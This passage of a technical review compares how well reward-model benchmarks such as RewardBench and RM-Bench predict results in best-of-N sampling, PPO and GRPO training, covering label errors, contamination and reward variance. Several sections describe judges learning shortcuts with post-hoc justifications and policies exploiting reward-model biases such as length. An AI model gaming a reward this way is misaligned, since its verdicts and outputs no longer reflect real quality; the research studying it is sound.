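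| Model | RewardBench Reasoning | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | RM-Bench chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B, from an ordinary chat model | 86.7 | 67.0 | 54.6 | 66.6 |
| RM-R1 7B, from a reasoning model | 87.0 | 83.9 | 56.2 | 64.0 |
| JudgeLRM 8B | 93.7 | 86.4 | 65.5 | 54.2 |
| RightDiff 8B | 86.2 | 75.9 | 63.2 | 73.1 |

Training RM-R1 from a reasoning model raised its accuracy on RM-Bench's mathematics pairs by 17 points, but changed its accuracy on RewardBench's Reasoning category by only 0.3 points. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

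Once a judge has the right answer, it can often choose the right solution just by comparing final answers. If it solves a share s of the problems and guesses on the rest, its accuracy is

s + (1 − s) / 2

A judge that solves 84% of the problems would therefore score 92%, about the same as the largest RM-R1 model, even if it found no errors in the wrong solutions. If the judge makes the same mistake as a wrong solution, it will probably do worse than guessing on that pair.

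*Confidence as a Reward* (2025) supports the link between solving problems and judging solutions. Across eight open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, scores on a mathematics test correlated at 0.83 with scores on RewardMATH. With only eight models, the true correlation could be from about 0.3 to 0.97. Newer and larger models also tend to be better at both tasks, which may explain part of the correlation.

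Comparing final answers doesn't work for code, because two correct programs can look quite different. The judge has to trace what each program does, which may be why a better starting model barely helped the 7B version of RM-R1 on code. Another option is to give the judge tools. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges with tools on pairs from RewardMATH, where these judges beat the ordinary ones by a wider margin than on RewardBench's mathematics pairs.

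### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

RM-R1's reinforcement learning rewards a correct verdict regardless of the reasoning behind it. The *RightDiff* experiments show how this kind of reward can fail. For instance, if the longer response usually wins, a model can learn to pick the longer one and then generate a plausible justification.

A RightDiff model lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material (such as a factual error) or immaterial (such as length). It then turns the material differences into criteria, applies them to both responses and gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues trained it on 50,000 examples written by a larger model, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 pairs that the model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts.

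In this second stage, the reward is

reward = verdict score × evidence score

The verdict score is 1 if the model picks the right response and 0 otherwise. The evidence score measures how well the differences and criteria the model lists match a reference list for that pair. Each claim can match only one item on the reference list, and claims beyond a set number don't count, so the model can't raise its score by making vague claims or too many of them.

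Chen and colleagues compared this reward with one based on the verdict alone. In the table, "Unsupported" is the percentage of verdicts that were correct but did not rest on the reference evidence.

| Training of the 8B model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 84.2 | 73.5 | 11.5 |
| Verdict reward | 85.4 | 71.8 | 21.6 |
| Verdict and evidence reward | 86.1 | 76.1 | 5.1 |

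The verdict reward improved the RewardBench score, lowered the RM-Bench score and nearly doubled the share of unsupported verdicts. We would expect this if the model had learned shortcuts that work on RewardBench but fail when style and correctness conflict. On a separate set of human-labeled pairs, the verdict reward raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.1%, but the model found only 54% of the reference evidence, down from 68%.

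The full method's low rate is less impressive because its training rewards agreement with the same kind of evidence that the test uses. Language models wrote that evidence, so it may omit a good reason behind a verdict marked "unsupported". The comparison between the first stage and the verdict reward is more convincing because neither trains directly on the evidence score.

RightDiff's main strength is chat. On RM-Bench, JudgeLRM beats it by 10 points on mathematics and 2 on code but trails by 19 on chat. The largest RM-R1 model scores higher than RightDiff on both RewardBench (90.9) and RM-Bench (83.9), although Chen and colleagues describe RightDiff as surpassing all open reward models.

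### Wrong labels and contamination

A reward model that judges every pair correctly will still lose points where the benchmark's label is wrong. Land and Bikel looked for such labels using the answers of 114 models to about 21,000 benchmark questions. Their method comes from item response theory, which psychologists developed for analyzing exams. The probability that a model agrees with a label is

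P(agree) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's overall ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a controls how quickly agreement changes with ability. Very weak models agree at a rate of c and very strong ones at a rate of d.

For each item, Land and Bikel fit two curves. As model ability rises, agreement with the label approaches 100% on the first curve (d = 1) and 0% on the second (d = 0). For example, if c is 0.5, a is 2 and b is 0, a model with an ability of 2 would agree 99% of the time under the first curve and 1% under the second. The method flags the item if the second curve fits the actual answers better.

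To check the method, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 weigh other strong models' assessments of each item. It judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious labels wrong, excluding questions with no clear answer. On RM-Bench, the flagged share is 1% to 3% for mathematics, 10% to 12% for code, and 32% for hard chat pairs, where the chosen answer is often a terse summary and the rejected one is a full account with a planted error.

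The code figures need caution because unit tests determined those labels, and strong models may rate a program with a subtle bug above one that works. The method can't distinguish this error from a wrong label, and Land and Bikel acknowledge that it fails when stronger models agree on a plausible wrong answer. GPT-5.4 might make the same mistake. Running the programs again would settle these cases.

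JudgeBench, another benchmark of pairs with one objectively correct answer, seems to have fairly reliable labels outside its knowledge category. Its pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, with labels based on answer keys or unit tests. Land and Bikel examined 249 pairs and flagged the labels of 14 of 102 in knowledge, 3 of 66 in reasoning, 3 of 44 in mathematics and 1 of 37 in coding. A judge that disagreed with all 21 flagged labels could score at most 92%, so differences between judges near that level would mean little.

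Wrong labels can also help reveal contamination, which occurs when benchmark material gets into a model's training data. A model that has seen a wrong label may repeat it, whereas one that has only learned to judge well should often disagree with it. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar reward models.

The Skywork V2 models have the best RM-Bench scores reported so far. Land and Bikel flagged the labels on about 12% of RM-Bench's hard pairs, averaged over its four domains. A judge that rejected all of those labels could score at most 88% on hard pairs, but the 40M version of the Skywork model scored 93.5%, so it must have agreed with many of the flagged labels.

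Contamination is one explanation, because Skywork's developers drew their 40 million pairs from public preference datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. They may instead have used benchmark results to decide which data or model versions to keep, which can tune a model to a benchmark even if it is never trained on the test pairs.

Some of the agreement could also have a more innocent explanation. A reward model that always put accuracy first would agree with the label on many of the flagged hard chat pairs, even though other judges prefer the more detailed answer. Land and Bikel say their result is a reason to investigate, not proof. They couldn't check for overlap because Skywork has not released the V2 training data.

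New prompts offer some protection against contamination. Most RewardBench 2 prompts were unpublished when Malik and colleagues collected them, but developers can now train on them or use benchmark scores to select models. RewardBench and RM-Bench have less protection because they reuse public mathematics and coding problems.

### Where learned reward models are still useful

A program can compare a mathematical answer with an answer key or run unit tests on code. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) calls these rule-based rewards and treats them as an alternative to learned reward models. Length and Markdown don't raise a rule-based reward. But the program needs an answer key or tests, which developers may have for training problems but users rarely have for their own questions.

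Without an answer key, people commonly generate several solutions and pick the most frequent answer. *AceMath* compared this majority vote with reward models on seven mathematics tests, with eight solutions per problem. The vote was right 65.0% of the time. Four general reward models that ranked high on RewardBench did worse, at 61.3% to 62.8%, even though about half of the training data for two of them was mathematics. AceMath-72B-RM reached 69.5%, and a perfect selector would have reached 77.2%.

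A specialist reward model can be worth using for mathematics, but a high RewardBench score isn't enough to identify one that is. Majority voting requires answers that a program can group, which rules out most proofs and essays.

Programs that check answers against a key still make mistakes when answers come in different forms. *AceMath* gives the example of 1/2 and 0.5, which a checker may treat as different. To reduce the effect of such errors on their training data, its developers used an existing reward model to rank the solutions that the checker had marked wrong. They then sampled from those with the lowest scores, which were less likely to be correct answers in an unexpected form.

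Learned models can also check the reasoning behind a correct answer. A policy may reach the right answer by guessing or by making two errors that cancel out, and a rule that checks only the final answer will still reward it. *FAPO* (2025) gives a judge the problem, the correct answer and the policy's solution, and asks it to find the first paragraph with an error. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) similarly instructs a judge to treat a solution as flawed if any step is invalid or unsupported, even if the answer is right.

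Neither RewardBench nor RM-Bench tests subtle-error pairs in which both solutions reach the same correct answer but one has flawed reasoning. A judge can't tell these solutions apart by solving the problem and comparing answers. *Reward Under Attack* tested leading process reward models on deliberately corrupted reasoning and found that they often missed the errors when the text still sounded careful.

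## Studies that train or select with the reward model

Developers use benchmarks to predict which reward model will give the best results in use. Researchers have tested this directly by using several reward models in the same setup and comparing the results with the models' benchmark scores. They find that the scores predict results well for best-of-N sampling but much less well for training a policy.

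### Best-of-N sampling

In the largest comparison, Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models. They had Tülu 3 8B SFT, an open language model that hadn't yet had preference training, write 16 responses to each prompt from seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and factual recall. They then used each reward model to pick one response per prompt. The average score of the picked responses correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

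Factuality was the domain most closely related to the results. Math scores predicted results well in both mathematics and coding. Focus and Ties scores were less predictive, probably because none of the seven tests measures those skills directly.

The correlation is this high partly because the 113 reward models vary widely in quality, so it doesn't show that the benchmark can rank the leading models. Among models whose scores varied only a third as much, the correlation would drop to about 0.51 if the results were just as noisy.

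Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, so we would expect accuracy to matter. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N. With an imperfect one, a larger N can make the result worse, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response that the model badly overrates. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) observed this on a set of coding problems in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Many reward models picked worse programs as the number of candidates grew toward 32. One of them, InternLM2-7B, scored the correct program above the incorrect one only 44% of the time.

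### Training with PPO

Malik and colleagues also trained Tülu 3 8B SFT with PPO, using 17 different reward models. Before PPO, it averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models with low RewardBench 2 scores generally produced weaker policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones, at about the level of a model trained with DPO on the same preference data (average 60.3).

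The plateau may partly reflect how they reported the results. For each reward model, they took the best intermediate version of the policy across various training settings. This could make a reward model that led to an early peak followed by a decline look as good as one that led to a lasting improvement.

Some reward models with high benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Most of these started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy was a Tülu model. Both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model, so a mismatch between reward model and policy can hurt results even within one model family. Results also fell when the reward model had trained only on the Skywork data and PPO used prompts from the Tülu data. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

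The evidence that RM-Bench predicts policy results is weaker. The RM-Bench paper reports on four reward models, each trained on a different preference dataset, and the policies trained with them using PPO. The policies' results on mathematics, code and safety had a correlation of 0.55 with RM-Bench accuracy (p = 0.07) and 0.21 with RewardBench accuracy (p = 0.51).

Those p-values are consistent with a calculation from 12 data points, one for each combination of four reward models and three kinds of task. Even if the 12 points were independent, the true correlation for RM-Bench could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.85, and results from the same policy are not independent. The developers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, because programs vary less in style. Such choices make it easier to find a correlation.

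Across the same four policies, the higher a reward model's hard accuracy on chat, the less its policy's score dropped when a chatbot test corrected for length and Markdown. We would expect this if a reward model passes its preference for elaborate answers on to the policy.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, compares reward models of different sizes. Higher RewardBench scores did not reliably lead to better chat results. When trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy tended to raise its scores by writing longer answers, while a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept answer length much more stable. The larger model also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, but the choice of reward model changed code results by less than 1%.

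### A test judged by people

Frick and colleagues built Preference Proxy Evaluations, the benchmark on which NormBT made almost no difference, to predict how people would rate the final language model. The first part contains 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, the site now called LMArena, on pairs of responses from 20 language models. The second contains 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model. To measure pairwise accuracy, the researchers pair correct responses with incorrect ones from the same 32, so a reward model can't use authorship to tell which is correct, and all the errors are ones the language model made itself.

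They then used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model wrote 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and another, picked at random, became the rejected one. They trained each copy with DPO on the resulting pairs and put all nine on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes over six days without knowing which model was which. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on the correctness pairs and the rating of the language model it helped train.

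| Reward model | Correctness accuracy | Rating of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 61 | 1172 |

The original Llama model was rated 1178, and each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points. The last four reward models therefore produced no measurable improvement. The best and worst models are 44 points apart, so visitors would prefer the best to the worst about 56% of the time.

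The two columns have a correlation of about 0.6, or about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B. Accuracy on the human votes predicted the outcome better, with a correlation of 0.77. That correlation rose to 0.80 when the researchers gave more weight to each reward model's weakest categories, perhaps because a policy can exploit a weakness in any one category. How well a reward model ranked the 20 language models overall had almost no relationship with the outcome.

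With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95. It is also the best of dozens of correlations that Frick and colleagues calculated, so chance may have inflated it. The benchmark votes and the final ratings both came from Chatbot Arena, so accuracy on the votes partly measures how well a reward model matches the tastes of that site's visitors.

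RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Frick and colleagues had selected reward models that did well on RewardBench, so those scores varied little. The result shows that RewardBench could not rank these leading models, but it does not show that a poor RewardBench score is a good sign.

The experiment also provides less evidence about PPO than about best-of-N. To build the DPO pairs, the researchers needed only to know which response scored highest, so the sizes of the score gaps had no effect on training.

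### Why equally accurate reward models give different results

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used a simulation to get more comparisons. They trained ten reward models on the same preference data after reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 combinations.

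For each combination, they measured how much of the possible improvement the substitute achieved:

share of the gain = (quality with the substitute − starting quality) / (quality with the true measure − starting quality)

If training on the true measure raises quality from 2 to 6 and training on a substitute raises it from 2 to 5, the substitute achieves 75% of the gain. Across the 90 combinations, RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with this share of 0.75 in best-of-N and 0.61 in PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

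The difference between the two uses was larger within some categories. The table shows the correlation between a reward model's accuracy in each category and the results on prompts from that category.

| Category | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Chat Hard | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Code | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Safety | 0.69 | 0.53 |

In PPO, accuracy on mathematics pairs barely predicted results on mathematics prompts. Accuracy on safety pairs predicted them better, with a correlation of 0.31. The clues to authorship in RewardBench's mathematics pairs can't fully explain this, because accuracy on the same pairs did help predict best-of-N results. Wen and colleagues suggest that the categories affect each other in PPO, which trains a single policy on all of them. Best-of-N handles each prompt separately.

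We can calculate what accuracy should tell us in the simplest case. Suppose each score is the true quality plus random error, with both normally distributed, and let d be the average real improvement for each point of improvement in the score. The equations that Wen and colleagues solve numerically then reduce to

accuracy = 1 − arccos(√d) / π

An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a d of 0.10, 75% to 0.50, and 90% to 0.90. In this case, accuracy is all we need to know about a reward model.

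The actual results don't follow this curve. When Wen and colleagues chose from more and more samples, quality held steady for some combinations and declined for others whose accuracy was about the same. A decline means that the errors were not purely random. For example, if a reward model's errors all favor long answers, choosing from more samples will keep producing longer answers, whereas random errors share no feature to select for.

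Which test pairs are most informative also depends on how the reward model is used. Accuracy best predicted best-of-N results when the chosen response was middling and the rejected one was poor. For PPO, the most predictive pairs had a chosen response that was among the best and a rejected one that was middling. Wen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's stronger optimization, which moves the policy toward better responses, so the reward model has to distinguish good ones from very good ones.

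The PPO runs omitted the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so the policy had more room to exploit the reward model's errors than it would in most RLHF. Randomly reversed labels are an artificial source of error, and real reward models also differ in their data, size and biases.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still be of little use in reinforcement learning. Suppose a policy writes working programs, programs with a one-letter bug, and nonsense. Two reward models rank these in the same order but with different gaps between the scores.

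| Program | Share of the policy's responses | Score from model A | Score from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 49% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One-letter bug | 49% | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Nonsense | 2% | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Both models have an accuracy of 100%, and both always pick a working program in best-of-N if there is one. For training, assume a very simple policy that has one adjustable number, called a logit, for each kind of program. A higher logit makes that program more likely. A step of policy gradient, the family of algorithms that includes PPO, changes each logit by

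learning rate × probability of the program × advantage

With a learning rate of 1, one step with model A raises the share of working programs from 49% to 61%, while one step with model B raises it to only 49.3%. The average score under model B is 0.95, so even the program with the bug has a small positive advantage. The step with model B mostly pushes the policy away from nonsense, which it hardly ever writes.

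Razin and colleagues analyze this problem through reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of a policy's own responses spread around their average. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

reward variance^(−1/3)

If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. The bound applies to both true quality and the reward model's own score, however accurate the reward model is.

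High variance alone isn't enough, though. In the example, the variance is less than 4 times as high under model A (0.29) as under model B (0.078), yet model A improves the policy about 40 times as fast. Most of the variance under model B comes from the rare nonsense responses. A useful reward model needs gaps between the rewards of common responses that differ in quality.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used RLOO to train a policy, the small language model Pythia 2.8B. They used ArmoRM as the measure of true quality and trained five reward models on its preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM with its scores divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which left every pair in the same order. The table shows four of these reward models and gives their accuracy first on the policy's own responses, then on responses from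 an existing dataset.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy, policy's responses | Accuracy, existing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| All training pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0 | 63.0 |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0 | 75.8 |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7 | 76.2 |
| ArmoRM with shrunken gaps | 0.11 | 100 | 100 |

The perfectly accurate reward model with shrunken gaps between its rewards improved the policy more slowly than less accurate models did. During roughly the first pass through the training prompts, one of the imperfect reward models improved true quality faster than ArmoRM itself. Halfway through that pass, the improvement in true quality correlated positively with reward variance (0.83) and negatively with accuracy on the existing dataset (−0.51).

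The negative correlation comes from a small set of reward models, including one with artificially shrunken gaps, so it doesn't mean that inaccuracy helps. The link with variance was weaker in two repetitions with a smaller policy, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.26.

Accuracy still mattered in these experiments. The average of accuracy and reward variance correlated with the improvement at 0.94, more strongly than either one alone. With longer training, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner, and true quality sometimes fell. Policies trained with accurate reward models also changed less to reach a given quality. In a separate comparison of four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model raised that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and true quality did not rise to match.

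The best of the four also depended on which policy the researchers trained. A reward model may score one policy's responses far apart and another's close together, so it can give the first policy a strong signal and the second a weak one. This may partly explain why Malik and colleagues' results fell when the reward model and policy had different origins, although they didn't test this.

### What a misordered close pair costs

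If model C gives 0.98 to the working program and 1.00 to the buggy one, it differs from model B only by swapping two nearly equal scores.

In best-of-N with four samples, model B returns a working program 93% of the time. Model C returns one only 7% of the time, because it picks a program with the bug whenever one is available. A single response taken without a reward model works 49% of the time.

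In ordinary policy gradient, the same mistake has little effect at first. One step with model C raises the share of programs with the bug from 49% to 49.3%. The effect becomes serious only if the reward model repeats this kind of mistake over many steps.

Some algorithms remove this protection. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt and calculates

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

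If a group has two working programs and two with the bug, model C gives the working programs 0.98 and the buggy ones 1.00. The average is 0.99 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so GRPO gives the working programs an advantage of −1 and the buggy ones +1. The advantages would be the same if the gap were 2 instead of 0.02, so GRPO reinforces the buggy programs as strongly as it would with the larger gap.

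One very different response in the group largely prevents this. Replacing one of the working programs with nonsense raises the standard deviation to 0.86, and the buggy program's advantage is then only 0.02 above the working one's. The danger is therefore greatest when a policy has stopped producing obviously bad responses and most groups contain only close ones.

The same rescaling also strengthens correct training signals. With model B, it would turn the tiny gap in favor of the working program into a full-strength update toward that program, which would solve the problem of slow learning. Rescaling is less helpful for near ties. Four equally good poems should give the policy almost nothing to learn, but GRPO will enlarge any small differences in their scores. If the longest poem always scores slightly higher, a negligible bias becomes a strong incentive to write longer poems.

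This argument follows from the formula but lacks direct experimental evidence. Razin and colleagues repeated their comparison of public reward models using GRPO, and again the best reward model depended on the policy. But they did not use GRPO with the reward model whose gaps they had shrunk, which would be a good test because GRPO should undo most of the shrinkage. The harmful effect could be tested by comparing GRPO with and without the division, using a reward model with known errors on close pairs.

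### When a misordering does no harm

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some errors hardly affect training. If a response scores below the policy's average, training makes it less likely, so it usually doesn't matter how much too low the score is, unless the response was the best one. An error on a response that the policy almost never generates also has little effect.

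An error that scores mediocre responses too low can even help when a policy writes them much more often than excellent ones. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62, so the best and mediocre responses both have positive advantages. But each logit grows in proportion to probability times advantage, which is 0.016 for the best response and 0.284 for the mediocre one. The policy first learns to write the mediocre response almost every time and may take very long to switch to the best one.

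If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1, only the best response has a positive advantage, and the policy moves toward it directly. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of time. Their proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and assumes that the responses don't share features. When the two better responses are similar, learning one can help the policy learn the other, so the error may save less time when they are a working program and a near-copy with a bug.

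Another test of the idea used a language model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained with GRPO to satisfy two constraints at once. When one constraint was much easier, giving half credit for each sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success led it to learn both. In other cases with unequal constraints, half credit worked and the stricter reward failed. A response with a subtle error should score below a correct one, but it isn't always clear how far below is best for training.

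### Attempts to find a better predictor

Shang and colleagues used this theory to modify pairwise accuracy. Their version does not penalize a misordered pair if the rejected response scores below the policy's average, since training would make that response less likely. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared both versions of accuracy with the improvement in quality.

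The modified measure was usually the better predictor, but its correlation with the improvement never reached 0.4, and some correlations were negative. Giving less weight to responses that the policy rarely generates did not consistently help. Rare responses therefore don't seem to be the main reason that accuracy predicts poorly.

These experiments are less informative about subtle errors because they used ArmoRM as the main measure of true quality, as Razin and colleagues did. ArmoRM scored only 53% on RM-Bench's code pairs, so a policy that learned to write subtle bugs might have scored as well, or nearly as well, on it. The researchers found similar trends when a GPT model judged the policies instead, which supports the results, although a language model can miss such errors too.

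Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, including 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. They used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The policy kept improving when trained with Qwen3-14B, but its results on other tests collapsed when it was trained with RRM-32B, even though its reward also rose steadily.

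The two reward models differed in how often they gave wrong reasons for correct verdicts. In one example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and one response is better because it is more sympathetic, but a judge may choose it because it has bullet points. Lai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro compare the reasoning for each correct verdict with a reference explanation. On RewardBench 2, the reasoning failed this check for 20% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts and 37% of RRM-32B's.

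They then compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that counts a verdict only if its reasoning also passes. Across seven reward models, the stricter measure had a far higher correlation with the trained policies' results. The table shows the published correlations next to the ones we get without RRM-32B.

| Benchmark | Accuracy, all seven | Accuracy, without RRM-32B | Stricter measure, all seven | Stricter measure, without RRM-32B |
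|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human votes | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Accuracy appears to predict poorly mostly because of one reward model. Among the other six, it predicts fairly well, though the stricter measure still does better. Six models is a very small sample, and two of them were trained on the same kind of check that the stricter measure uses.

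RRM-32B is nevertheless the kind of reward model that a developer most needs to avoid, and ordinary accuracy did not reveal this. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on the preferences of individual users and reports that its scores track best-of-N and PPO results better than other benchmarks do. For a specific project, a short training run with each leading candidate would give more direct evidence, as long as the developer judges the resulting policies by something other than the reward model's own scores.
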